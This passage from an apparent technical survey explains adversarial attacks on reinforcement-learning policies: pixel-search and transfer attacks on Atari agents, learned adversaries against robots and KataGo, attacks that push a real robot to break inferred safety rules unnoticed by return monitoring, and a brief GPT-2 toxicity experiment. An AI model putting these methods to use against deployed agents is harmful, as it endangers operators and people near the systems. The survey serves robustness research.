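where a<sub>o</sub> is the action that the victim would choose on the clean image. A positive score means that another action has overtaken it, so a victim that always takes its most probable action will change its choice. The search is a genetic algorithm with ten candidates. In each round it keeps the best two and replaces the rest with combinations and random variations. It stops at the first positive score, or after 400 evaluations.

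Qu and colleagues tested policies from four training algorithms, and changing one pixel in the attacked frames cut the Breakout score by more than half for all four. On Qbert, changing two pixels cut a DQN policy's score from 10,000 to zero, and on most of the six games four pixels were enough to defeat the policies almost completely. These results are hard to compare with those of an FGSM attack, which changes every pixel slightly, because the few pixels changed here could take any value from black to white.

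Qu and colleagues also saved queries by attacking only frames in which the victim strongly preferred one action. On Pong, these are mostly frames with the ball close to the paddle. On Breakout, changing one pixel in an average of six frames out of about 535 reduced the DQN policy's score from 224 to 13.7. The six searches used at most 2,400 queries, and checking the strength of the victim's preference required one more per frame. The 535-frame episode therefore took about 3,000 queries, far fewer than the 56,448 needed for one full finite-difference gradient.

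An 84 by 84 image allows about 1.8 million one-pixel changes, and 400 evaluations cover about 0.02% of them. Success with so few tries suggests that harmful changes were fairly common in the chosen frames. Perturbations also carried over between frames. Qu and colleagues found that a search usually finished much faster when it started from the previous solution, and in some frames the old solution worked without any search. Researchers also use differential evolution, a related method, to find adversaries for training.

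### Using the gradient of another policy

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a surrogate policy for the victim's task, computes a perturbation from the surrogate's gradient, and sends the perturbed observation to the victim. The attacker makes no trial queries while the attack runs. The attack works if the two policies respond similarly to small changes in the observation.

The linear policy with equal weights shows how similar the surrogate and the victim have to be. If the surrogate's gradient has the same sign as the victim's for a share q of the inputs, the perturbation has 2q − 1 times the effect of a white-box attack. Agreement on 60% of the signs therefore gives a fifth of the full effect. With 28,224 inputs, that is about 42 times the effect of an average random pattern. With 17 inputs, it is roughly the same as the random pattern's effect, although it pushes the output in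 the intended direction. A mediocre surrogate can therefore be useful against a policy that takes images as input and nearly useless against one that takes only a few sensor readings.

An early study, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), tested attackers with two levels of knowledge. The first attacker knew the game, the network architecture, the training algorithm and its settings, but not the victim's random initialisation. The second did not know the training algorithm or its settings either. The experiment covered four Atari games and three algorithms: DQN, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). For each game and algorithm, the researchers trained five policies from different random seeds and kept up to three of the best. They then used FGSM to compute perturbations on one policy and used those perturbations to attack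 another.

White-box attacks did the most damage, followed by attacks from a policy trained with a different seed, then attacks from a policy trained with a different algorithm. Attacks across algorithms still lowered the score substantially on most games, especially with larger budgets. When the attacker concentrated the change on a few pixels, they were nearly as effective as white-box attacks for most combinations of game and algorithm.

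These conditions favored the attacker because all the policies had the same network architecture, so even the second condition did not test a surrogate with a different design. Training each TRPO or A3C policy to serve as a surrogate also took 200 million steps in the game and up to two days of computing. This training did not involve the victim, which helps an attacker stay hidden, but it did require access to the victim's own game.

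Later work relaxed this last requirement. A *snooping* attacker can only eavesdrop on parts of the exchange between the victim and its environment. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that models trained on tasks merely similar to the victim's, even with very different training objectives, produced perturbations that significantly reduced the scores of Atari policies.

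An attacker who can query the victim can train the surrogate to imitate it. Xiao and colleagues recorded the victim's value for every action in many observations, converted the values into probabilities, and trained the surrogate to match them by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence. On the driving simulator, FGSM attacks from these surrogates did more damage than attacks from independently trained ones, whether or not the imitating surrogate had the victim's architecture. Finite-difference attacks also did more damage than attacks from the independently trained surrogates.

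A transfer attack can fail without warning, because a perturbation that works on the surrogate may not work on the victim. Yu and Sun's *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that transfer attacks therefore cannot show how vulnerable a policy is. Their attack uses no surrogate and learns from the rewards that follow the victim's actions.

### Learning how much each false image costs

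In November 2025, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, described an attack that learns from the victim's rewards but still uses gradients. Its targets control simulated robots from camera images, which makes both finite differences and random search expensive. The attacker trains four networks:

- A generator takes the clean image and outputs a perturbation within the budget.
- A shadow critic estimates the return that the victim will earn after it sees a perturbed image and acts on it.
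- A discriminator tries to tell perturbed images from clean ones, which pushes the generator towards changes that are hard to see.
- A world model predicts the next image and reward, so that some of the training can take place outside the real environment.

Training alternates between two stages. In one, the generator stays fixed while the victim acts on perturbed images, and the critic learns from the rewards. In the other, the critic stays fixed while the generator learns to produce images for which the critic estimates a low return. After training, the generator perturbs each image in one forward pass, without queries.

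The generator's gradient passes through the critic's image input but not through the victim's action, because the attacker cannot differentiate the victim. This method resembles the attack that lowers V(o<sub>t</sub> + δ), which barely harmed the PPO walker because its critic evaluated a false posture as if it were real. The shadow critic avoids this error by learning from perturbed images and the rewards that followed them. When Huang and colleagues trained it on clean images instead, the attack became weaker on all five tasks. On Walker Walk, the victim's reward under attack rose from 36 to 118.

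The table gives the victim's average reward on four of the five tasks, with ε = 8/255. Without an attack, rewards are close to 900, and a lower reward means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Access | Victim queries in training | Victim queries per attacked step | Cheetah Run | Walker Walk | Reacher Hard | Hopper Stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 859 | 944 | 871 | 850 |
| PGD | White-box | 0 | 20 | 151 | 343 | 232 | 1.9 |
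| Carlini–Wagner (C&W) | White-box | 0 | 20 | 183 | 439 | 332 | 8.2 |
| Victim's critic | White-box | 0 | 20 | 118 | 231 | 214 | 8.5 |
| MAD | White-box | 0 | 11 | 29 | 150 | 26 | 1.3 |
| PA-AD, adapted | White-box | 4 million | 0 | 147 | 324 | 45 | 25 |
| SimBA | Black-box | 0 | 400 | 52 | 69 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Square Attack | Black-box | 0 | 202 | 183 | 752 | 871 | 652 |
| Learned adversary | Black-box | 4 million | 0 | 272 | 631 | 593 | 332 |
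| SEBA | Black-box | 800,000 | 0 | 1.6 | 36 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

C&W searches for a small perturbation by numerical optimisation, and SimBA searches by testing one direction at a time. SEBA's training takes 800,000 queries, as many as Square Attack uses in about 4,000 steps or SimBA in about 2,000, so SEBA needs fewer queries overall if the attacker plans to attack for longer than that. SEBA also needs 160,000 steps in the real environment. Without its world model, it needs 800,000 steps for an attack of about the same strength.

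Huang and colleagues claim that SEBA surpasses all existing white-box and black-box baselines on these visual control tasks. The figures support this for the versions they tested, although the difference between SEBA and MAD on Hopper Stand is far smaller than the variation between runs. The white-box comparison has two weaknesses. PGD, C&W, MAD and the critic-based attack solve a separate problem at each step, using at most 20 passes through the victim each time. PA-AD was the only white-box attack that plans ahead, and the version tested may have lost its main advantage. The original uses the victim's gradients to find each perturbation, whereas the adapted version made no calls to the victim during the attack, and Huang and colleagues describe it as choosing some 20,000 pixel changes directly.

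PA-AD was stronger than SEBA on three Atari games. It reduced the victim's Pong score from 21 to −21, while SEBA reduced it to 3. On Alien, PA-AD reduced the score from 8,858 to 443, and SEBA reduced it to 982. A white-box attacker could also run SEBA, which needs less access than they have. SEBA's success on visual control shows that the tested gradient attacks were far from optimal, but it does not show that knowing the parameters is a disadvantage.

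### Attacking from recordings

SEBA needs access to the victim for hundreds of thousands of steps, while the 2026 attack by Fan and colleagues needs only 20 recorded episodes and a practice environment. In the latter, the attacker tries to make the victim break safety rules, such as a speed limit, that the attacker has never seen.

The attacker first has to guess the rules. They train their own policy to earn reward in the environment, and train a constraint network ĉ to output −1 for observations from the recordings and +1 for observations from their policy. Situations that their policy reaches but the safe policy in the recordings avoids therefore receive high scores. The attacker then trains their policy further, with a penalty for high scores, and updates the network again. After two rounds of 6,000 steps each, the resulting policy π̂ becomes the surrogate. The attacker also trains a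 dynamics model f on the recordings to predict the next observation from the current one and an action.

At each step of the attack, 25 steps of PGD look for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\hat c\Big(f\big(o_t,\;\hat\pi(o_t+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

The surrogate predicts how the victim would respond to the false observation, the dynamics model predicts where that response would lead, and the constraint network scores the result. The dynamics model receives the true observation, as in Zhang and colleagues' correction to critic-based attacks. The surrogate supplies the term ∂π/∂o, which Robust Sarsa needed the victim's parameters to compute. The objective covers only one step ahead, so the attack ignores longer-term effects, as most white-box attacks do.

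Fan and colleagues ran tests on four simulated car and drone tasks and one driving map, each with three budgets. On the CarRun task, the largest budget raised violations from 0.1 to 257 per 300-step episode. On the driving map, violations rose from almost zero to 12 per episode while the victim's return fell by only 4%, so a developer who monitored only the return would probably have missed the attack.

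The attack caused more violations than every baseline with the same access to the victim in 12 of the 15 conditions, but those baselines were forms of random noise, which are easy to beat. In 7 of the 12, it also did more damage than two reference attacks that used the victim's own reward and cost critics. That count excludes the attacks that used the victim's gradients to change its action as much as possible. The choice of budgets may also have helped the attack slightly. The DroneCircle comparison used smaller budgets because larger ones made the drone fail early, which lowered the number of violations per episode.

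In the other three conditions, CarRun with the smallest budget and DroneRun with the two smaller ones, the attack did less damage than random noise. The inferred constraint is a likely weak point, because the network learns to separate the demonstrator from the attacker's policy, and the two may differ in ways unrelated to safety. On CarRun, where violations are very rare, learning the constraint from the victim's own recordings failed for some victims. Recordings from another policy for the same task worked in those cases, and the resulting attack raised one victim's violations from 0 to 130 per episode. Across 33 comparisons, recordings from another policy were typically about as useful as the victim's own, so keeping one policy's recordings secret gives little protection if similar recordings are public.

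Fan and colleagues also attacked a real wheeled robot on an indoor track. They ran two attack objectives with the victim's gradients and then with the surrogate's, so they could directly measure how much the victim's gradients help the attacker. The cost is the share of 300 steps in which the robot drove too fast, turned too fast, or could not drive because it had already left the track.

| Objective | Victim's gradients | Surrogate's gradients |
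|---|---|---|
| Change the action as much as possible | 84% cost; left the track in 5 of 5 runs | 35% cost; left the track in 4 of 10 runs |
| Raise the inferred constraint score | 82% cost; left the track in 5 of 5 runs | 65% cost; left the track in 17 of 19 runs |

Without an attack the cost was 9%, and random noise did not raise it. Without the victim's gradients, the action-change attack was 49 percentage points weaker and the constraint attack 17 points weaker, though the second difference could be due to chance with so few runs. A plausible reason for the contrast is that the input change that most alters the surrogate's action need not alter the victim's much, whereas both policies have to steer the same robot round the same track. The attacker altered the 130 numbers that the robot's software computes from its camera and motion sensors. Fooling the camera itself would be harder, and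 Fan and colleagues did not try it.

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* considers attackers who can read the agents' observations but not their actions, which is too little to train a surrogate. Its Misalign attack trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates. It then uses PGD to search for perturbations that maximize the network's prediction error, so that the agents see conflicting versions of the same scene. For example, two agents chasing one target might see it in different places. The network can learn from as few as 1,000 steps of observations, and in several of the 22 tasks the attack matched or beat attacks that used an imitation surrogate.

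A second attack, Hadamard, adds a fixed pattern of +ε and −ε to each agent's observation without reading anything. Every pair of patterns is orthogonal, meaning that their entrywise products sum to zero. With four readings and ε = 0.1, two agents might receive (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). This is meant to push the agents in unrelated directions, and the attacker needs to know only the number of agents and the size and range of their observations. Both attacks exploit the agents' need to agree. A lone walker has no teammates, so Misalign would have nothing to predict from, and Hadamard would just add one arbitrary pattern of signs.

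## Adversaries that are themselves trained policies

An attacker can train a second policy by reinforcement learning and reward it whenever the victim earns less. This policy can find plans that single-step attacks miss, such as making the walker lean now and toppling it later.

### Folding the victim into the environment

Standard reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the learner's own action. With two agents, they also depend on what the other agent does. Suppose that the adversary takes action b in state s, the victim takes action a, and the game moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, b, a). If the victim's policy π is fixed, averaging over its actions removes a from the problem:

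$$T_{\text{adv}}(s'\mid s,b)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,b,a)$$

Training the adversary doesn't require knowing π or T, because every step of play provides a sample from T<sub>adv</sub>. If the victim were still learning, π would change during the adversary's training, and a strategy that had worked could stop working.

Gleave and colleagues used this reduction for opponents. Zhang and colleagues gave a version for false observations in 2020, and *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) gives one for altered actions. In each case, the adversary's reward is the negative of the victim's.

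| What the adversary controls | Its action | What happens in one step |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's body | A move b | The victim draws a from π(· \| s), and the physics responds to a and b |
| Errors in the observation | A perturbation δ | The victim draws a from π(· \| s + δ), and the physics responds to a |
| Errors in the action | A perturbation δ | The victim draws a from π(· \| s), and the physics responds to a + δ |

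For observation errors, the attacked victim's value Ṽ satisfies the standard optimality equation of this new problem with the sign reversed. Reinforcement learning can approximate the solution from trial episodes alone. In the two-step walking example, the adversary can learn the value of the lean because its trials include its own second attack.

The reduction also requires the adversary to see the whole state. If the victim has a memory, the state includes the contents of that memory, which an outside adversary cannot see. The adversary can still train, but only with incomplete information.

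Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, applied the method to observation errors. Their adversary is a neural network that outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the budget. They first tested it on a small grid where the victim earns 1 point at a target and loses 1 point at each trap. The victim's policy was a lookup table, so it had no input gradient. The adversary shifted the victim's apparent position by one cell and repeatedly made it walk into a trap. Some policies are therefore fragile even though they aren't neural networks, and an attacker can discover this without the victim's gradients.

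On two simulated robots, Robust Sarsa made the victims stop moving, which left them with small positive returns. The learned adversary made the same victims run backwards and collect large negative returns. Zhang and colleagues then used this adversary in ATLA training.

### A director and an actor

A network that outputs perturbations directly must choose one number for every input, or 28,224 numbers for a stack of four Atari frames. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, reduced this search with PA-AD, which divides the work between a trained network, the director, and a gradient attack, the actor. One step of PA-AD training runs as follows:

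1. The director receives the true observation and outputs the change it wants in the victim's behaviour.
2. The actor uses the victim's input gradient to find an observation error, within the budget, that produces this change.
3. The victim acts on the false observation, and the environment responds from the true state.
4. The director receives the negative of the victim's reward and updates itself by an ordinary reinforcement-learning method.

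The director's output depends on the kind of victim. For one that always takes its top-rated action, the director names a target action. For continuous torques it names a target set of torques, and the actor makes the victim's output as close to them as possible. For a victim that samples from a list of actions, the director outputs a direction d, with one entry per action. The entries sum to zero because a rise in one probability requires a fall in others. The actor then looks for the false observation õ that maximises

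$$\big\|\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde o)-\pi(\cdot\mid o_t)\big\|+\lambda\cos\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde o)-\pi(\cdot\mid o_t),\,d\big)$$

The first term rewards a large change in the action probabilities, and the second rewards a change in the requested direction. Sun and colleagues set λ to 1 and solved the problem approximately with a single FGSM step.

The director therefore chooses 6 numbers for the walker, where a direct adversary chooses 17. On Atari it chooses among at most 18 actions. In principle, this smaller search can still find a strongest attack, because Sun and colleagues proved that some strongest attack always pushes the victim's action probabilities as far as the budget allows in some direction. At any one state, as the probabilities move along a straight line, the return either rises throughout or falls throughout. If a small push in some direction hurts the victim, a larger push in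 that direction hurts at least as much. The director therefore only needs to learn the direction, and the actor can work out how far to push.

MAD also pushes the victim's action as far as it can, but always in the direction that allows the largest change. A director can learn to choose a smaller change that does more harm later, such as the walker's lean.

The proof assumes a perfect director and an actor that solves its problem exactly. Neither is realistic, so Sun and colleagues tested the attack on ordinary PPO policies for four simulated robots, including the planar runner HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The table gives the average return over 50 episodes.

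| Attack | Victim's gradients | Hopper, 11 readings | Walker2D, 17 readings | HalfCheetah, 17 readings | Ant, 111 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | No | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| MAD | Yes | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Robust Sarsa | Yes | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| Directly learned perturbation | No | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
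| PA-AD | Yes | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

Both learned adversaries did more damage than the single-step attacks on all four robots, although the differences on Walker2D were small compared with the variation between episodes. PA-AD's advantage over the direct adversary was largest on Ant, which has the most readings, but the direct adversary was stronger on HalfCheetah. With the same budget, MAD and random noise did far more harm to this Walker2D policy than to the one Zhang and colleagues attacked in 2020. Two policies trained for the same task can therefore differ a good deal in how fragile they are.

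The direct adversary failed almost completely on Atari. On Pong, with a budget of 0.0002, a DQN policy still scored 20 out of 21 against it, but scored −21 against PA-AD after the same number of training steps. PA-AD produced the lowest score in all 13 combinations of game and victim, though its lead over the best single-step attack was sometimes slight. On Seaquest, for example, a DQN victim scored 2,304 against PA-AD and 2,337 against a gradient attack with momentum.

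These comparisons do not separate the effect of PA-AD's gradients from the effect of its smaller search, since the direct adversary had neither. An attacker could keep the director and replace the actor with a gradient-free method. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) divides a black-box attack on a team in a similar way. A trained policy picks one team member and a harmful action for it, and a second stage searches for a false observation that makes that member take the action.

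Like the adapted PA-AD in the SEBA comparison, the PA-AD baseline in Wang and colleagues' 2026 work on DreamerV3 departs from this design. They describe it as a network that outputs the perturbation itself, which makes it the direct adversary that Sun and colleagues found ineffective on images.

### Opponents that win without playing well

An opponent that can only move its own body cannot use PA-AD's actor. In 2019, Gleave and colleagues showed how much damage such an opponent could still do. Their victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. In self-play, policies improve by competing against earlier versions of each other. Gleave and colleagues froze these victims and trained each adversary against one of them for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The adversary was rewarded only at the end of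 each episode, positively for a win and negatively for a loss or a draw.

In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker to reach a finish line. The ordinary blocker, trained by self-play, stopped the runner in 47% of episodes. The adversary never stood up, yet it stopped the runner in 86%. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without being touched.

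The 3% figure covers a single training run, which took about eight hours on four processor cores, but each reported adversary was the best of five runs. Together, the five runs took 100 million steps, still only 15% of a victim's training at most. Neither percentage includes the search for training settings, which Gleave and colleagues chose partly by trying 100 random combinations on two of the games.

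Gleave and colleagues then investigated why the runner fell. They replaced its readings of the blocker's position with fixed values, so it could not see its opponent. This "masked" runner did worse than before against the ordinary blocker, losing 78% of episodes, but it won 99% against the adversary. The adversary had therefore caused the harm through what the runner observed, not by physically getting in its way.

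Unfamiliar behaviour alone did not explain the result either. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of episodes in this game. In a penalty shoot-out between two robots, however, random and limp opponents won 30–50%, so some of those victims were already vulnerable to unfamiliar behaviour.

The attack was weaker in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of episodes, less than ordinary opponents did. It did worse still when both wrestlers were four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer readings it can influence, 15 joint positions compared with 24 for a humanoid. A four-legged robot is also harder to tip over, so the comparison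 does not isolate the effect of having fewer readings.

These victims were far from expert, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network that suggests moves with a tree search that looks ahead. An adversary with randomly set parameters would lose every game against the full-strength program and learn slowly, so they started with an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

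The first adversary got KataGo's network to end the game too soon, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that prevented this mistake, the same method found another weakness, in which KataGo lets a large ring of its own stones be captured. This second adversary took less than 14% of KataGo's training computation. It won 72% of games even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat any human. Both adversaries lose to amateur players.

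The Go adversary had more access than the robots' opponents, because it could run KataGo's network on any position, though it could not see the weights. When its own search reached a position with KataGo to move, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. Against a KataGo that examined eight positions per move, the first adversary won 15% of games when it predicted replies from the network alone, and 88% when it also simulated KataGo's search, which made its predictions more accurate. Output queries can thus give an adversary the model of its victim that it otherwise lacks, but this takes much more computation.

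An attacker may also see only part of the state. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) considers a team of adversaries that loses sight of some members of the victim team behind obstacles or beyond sensor range. It trains a separate adversarial policy for each number of visible victims, from none to all, and switches between these policies during play. Some of these situations are rare, so each policy also learns from some of the experience collected in similar situations. In two simulated team games, this was more effective than training a single adversarial policy.

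Teams also complicate the adversary's reward and make the results harder to interpret. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that an adversary trained on the negated victim reward receives little except penalties at first, which makes learning difficult. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to avoid relying on a fixed reward by adapting it as the adversary interacts with the victim. The neutral-agent paper also criticises an earlier attack that turned members of a cooperative team against the rest, because the team may have failed only from losing a useful member. A test with an idle teammate would help to separate that effect from harm caused by the adversary's actions, much as the limp blocker did for Gleave and colleagues.

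### What an adversary gains from reading activations

Casper and colleagues measured how much an adversarial policy gains from access to its victim's internals. They used a simulated football game in which each policy controlled a team of 11 and chose among 19 actions. Each policy's input was 72 by 96 maps showing the players and the ball over the last four steps. A policy earned 1 point for scoring a goal, lost 1 for conceding, and gained 0.1 for each tenth of the pitch it advanced the ball.

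Twenty victims trained for 50 million steps each, half against a rule-based program and half against another learned policy. Adversaries then trained against the frozen victims with PPO, also for 50 million steps. All the adversaries received the maps, but they differed in what else they received from the victim at each step. The p-values come from one-sided tests of whether each type of adversary outperformed the control, and a small value means that chance alone would rarely produce an advantage that large.

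| Condition | Extra input from the victim | p-value against the control |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box control | Nothing | – |
| Action and value | Probabilities of the 19 actions, and the critic's value estimate | 0.00638 |
| Latent | Activations of the network's final hidden layer | 0.00001 |
| Full | All of the above | 0.00002 |

The action probabilities show the adversary what the victim is likely to do next. The value estimate helps it train its own critic, because one side's expected gain is roughly the other's expected loss. The activations summarise how the victim's network represents the current state of play. Adversaries given the activations, with or without the other inputs, did as well after 5 million steps as the control did after 50 million.

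These adversaries took the victim's internal values as extra inputs to their own networks and never differentiated through the victim. Training would have gone the same way if a non-differentiable program had supplied the same values. The experiment therefore measures how much an adversary gains from reading a policy's internals, not from using its input gradient.

With unlimited training, the black-box control could have learned to compute the extra inputs itself. Both players see the same maps and the victim's parameters are fixed, so the victim's activations, values and action probabilities all follow from those maps. The gap after 50 million steps therefore means that the control had not yet reached the best possible attack, and that access to the victim's internals made learning much faster. This speed matters most when interaction with the victim is expensive or limited.

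The adversaries may have learned faster because the activations revealed weaknesses of the particular victim, or because the activations came from a network with 50 million steps of football training, which left the adversaries with less to learn about interpreting the maps. Giving some adversaries the activations of a different trained player would have distinguished between these explanations, but none of the four conditions did so. The second explanation fits the action-and-value condition less well, because those 20 numbers contain little information about the players' positions. The advantage in that condition was also the least certain of the three, though it remains significant at the 5% level after correcting for three tests (0.00638 × 3 ≈ 0.019).

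Casper and colleagues ran a similar comparison on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using adversaries that altered the model's activations to make it produce toxic text. Only the white-box adversaries could read the activations before changing them. With nine adversaries of each type, the white-box group performed better after 90,000 training steps (p = 0.00193), but by 150,000 steps the two groups performed about equally well.

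## When query-only attacks beat gradient attacks

An attacker who holds the victim's parameters can run a private copy of the network, send it as many queries as the hardware allows, and ignore its gradients. Every black-box attack is therefore open to a white-box attacker too. Let 𝓑 be the set of attacks that a given amount of computing allows without the parameters, 𝓦 the set it allows with them, and J(ν) the victim's expected return under attack ν. Then

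$$\mathcal B\subseteq\mathcal W\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\min_{\nu\in\mathcal W}J(\nu)\le\min_{\nu\in\mathcal B}J(\nu)$$

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner relied on this argument for image classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). It also holds for policies if both attackers have the same access to the environment. An attacker with a leaked parameter file but no simulator could not train an adversary by trial and error, and might do less damage than one with a simulator but no parameters.

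The inequality compares the best attack in each set, and nobody knows in advance which attack that is. An attacker unsure whether to use a gradient method or a search can run both on the copy and keep the more damaging attack, though this takes the combined computation of the two. So when a published black-box attack beats a white-box one, this shows that one algorithm outperformed another at the budgets tested, and is not evidence that hiding the parameters makes a policy easier to attack.

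### Why a gradient attack can lose

When a query-only attack beats a gradient attack in a control task, the cause is often that the gradient attack's loss measures only the effect on the current action. MAD did less damage than Sun and colleagues' directly learned adversary on all four robots, although its gradients may have been perfectly accurate. An attack with this kind of loss can make a walker take a clumsy step when a forward lean would have made it fall later.

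In other cases, query-only attacks do better because they have a larger budget. In the SEBA experiments by Huang and colleagues, SimBA made 20 times as many queries per attacked step as PGD, which may explain some of its wins.

Sometimes the attacker cannot differentiate part of the system, such as the rules of Casper and colleagues' football game. Often only one component is non-differentiable, and the attacker can then use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. The attacker runs the real component when computing the output but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

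For example, suppose a robot's software rounds a reading o to the nearest 0.1 before the policy computes a = 0.8 × round(o). The true derivative is zero almost everywhere. With BPDA, the attacker computes the derivative as if rounding left the reading unchanged, and gets 0.8. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 then raises a reading of 0.43 to 0.48, which rounds to 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the action rises by 0.08.

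The remaining cause is gradient masking, where the attacker can compute a gradient but it leads away from the harmful perturbations. A loss with small ripples on a steady slope is enough to produce it:

$$L(\delta)=5\delta-0.1\sin(100\,\delta),\qquad |\delta|\le 0.1$$

The loss rises overall as δ grows, but its slope at δ = 0 is 5 − 10 = −5, so an attacker who follows the gradient lowers the reading.

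| Attack | Final δ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −0.1 | −0.55 |
| PGD with very small steps | −0.010 | 0.03 |
| Query both ends of the range and keep the worse | 0.1 | 0.55 |

PGD climbs the nearest ripple and stops there, whereas two queries find the worst perturbation in the range without any gradient. Finite differences with a tiny step size h would fail just as FGSM does, but with h = 0.1 they give a slope of about +5.5 because the wider step averages over the ripples.

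Athalye and colleagues described three ways in which a defence can spoil gradients. It can include steps that have no useful derivative, such as rounding. It can randomise its inputs, so that the gradient for one random draw misrepresents the average, though an attacker can respond by averaging the gradient over many draws. Or it can chain so many computations together that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences for image classifiers accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on such effects. Their adapted attacks, which still used gradients, defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

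### Classifiers trained by policy gradient

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026), Zou, Zhao and colleagues reported that query-only attacks beat gradient attacks by a large margin, which looks like gradient masking. They attacked image classifiers and treated classification as a single-step task in which the image is the observation, the chosen label is the action, and the reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. Because no action affects a later observation, short-sightedness cannot explain the results, but the results also don't show how a control policy would behave.

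The main experiments used a six-layer convolutional network and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One version of the network learned from the correct labels by standard supervised learning, while the other chose labels and learned by policy gradient, picking at random half the time. Zou and colleagues also trained both versions with perturbed images mixed in. The table gives the percentage of test images each classifier labelled correctly.

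| Attack | Supervised | Supervised, adversarially trained | Policy gradient | Policy gradient, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74 | 90.11 | 88.50 | 87.63 |
| PGD, total change up to 7.0 | 5.00 | 4.96 | 55.77 | 48.63 |
| PGD examples made on the supervised classifier, same budget | 5.81 | 9.53 | 8.29 | 30.88 |
| PGD, each value changed by up to 8/255 | 13.35 | 25.08 | 15.76 | 38.49 |
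| AutoAttack: APGD-CE | 15.42 | 24.87 | 16.71 | 36.27 |
| AutoAttack: APGD-T | 13.58 | 21.77 | 13.73 | 35.40 |
| AutoAttack: FAB-T | 13.58 | 21.77 | 13.73 | 35.40 |
| AutoAttack: Square Attack | 11.60 | 19.55 | 11.96 | 32.41 |

The policy-gradient classifier seemed far more robust than the supervised one when PGD used the attacked classifier's gradients. But a black-box attack, using examples computed on the supervised classifier, cut the policy-gradient classifier's accuracy to 8.29%. Both attacks ran PGD for 250 steps with the same budget, so the comparison is fair. Harmful perturbations existed, but PGD failed to find them from the victim's own gradients. A white-box attacker could have run the transfer attack too, since training the supervised surrogate required only the training images and the network's architecture.

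The budget of 7.0 limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, it allows a change of about 32/255 in each. The budget in the fourth row limits each value separately. Under that limit, ordinary PGD reduced the policy-gradient classifier's accuracy to 15.76%, only about two points above the supervised classifier's.

#### What the AutoAttack figures measure

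*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning for each new defence. Two of them use APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes. APGD-CE uses the ordinary classification loss, and APGD-T aims for particular wrong labels. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack searches without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported.

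Zou and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy from 55.77% under PGD to 16.71% under APGD-CE as the effect of a stronger attack. The supervised classifier's results make this doubtful, because its accuracy was higher under APGD-CE (15.42%) than under PGD (5.00%). The two attacks probably used different kinds of budget. Zou and colleagues give AutoAttack's budget as 7.0 without naming the norm, but all four APGD-CE accuracies are within about two points of those under PGD with a limit of 8/255 per value. If AutoAttack's limit was 7/255 per value, most of the drop came from the change of norm. The classifiers may also have been different, because the accuracies without an attack differ by up to three points between the two sets of results.

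The Square Attack figures also need care because they appear to be cumulative. The standard AutoAttack software runs its four attacks in order, passes on only the images that earlier attacks failed to fool, and reports the remaining accuracy. In the published figures, accuracy never rises from one attack to the next, and the FAB-T figure equals the APGD-T figure to two decimal places for all 12 classifiers that Zou and colleagues tested this way, on three sets of images. That many ties would be unlikely if each attack had been run separately on all the images.

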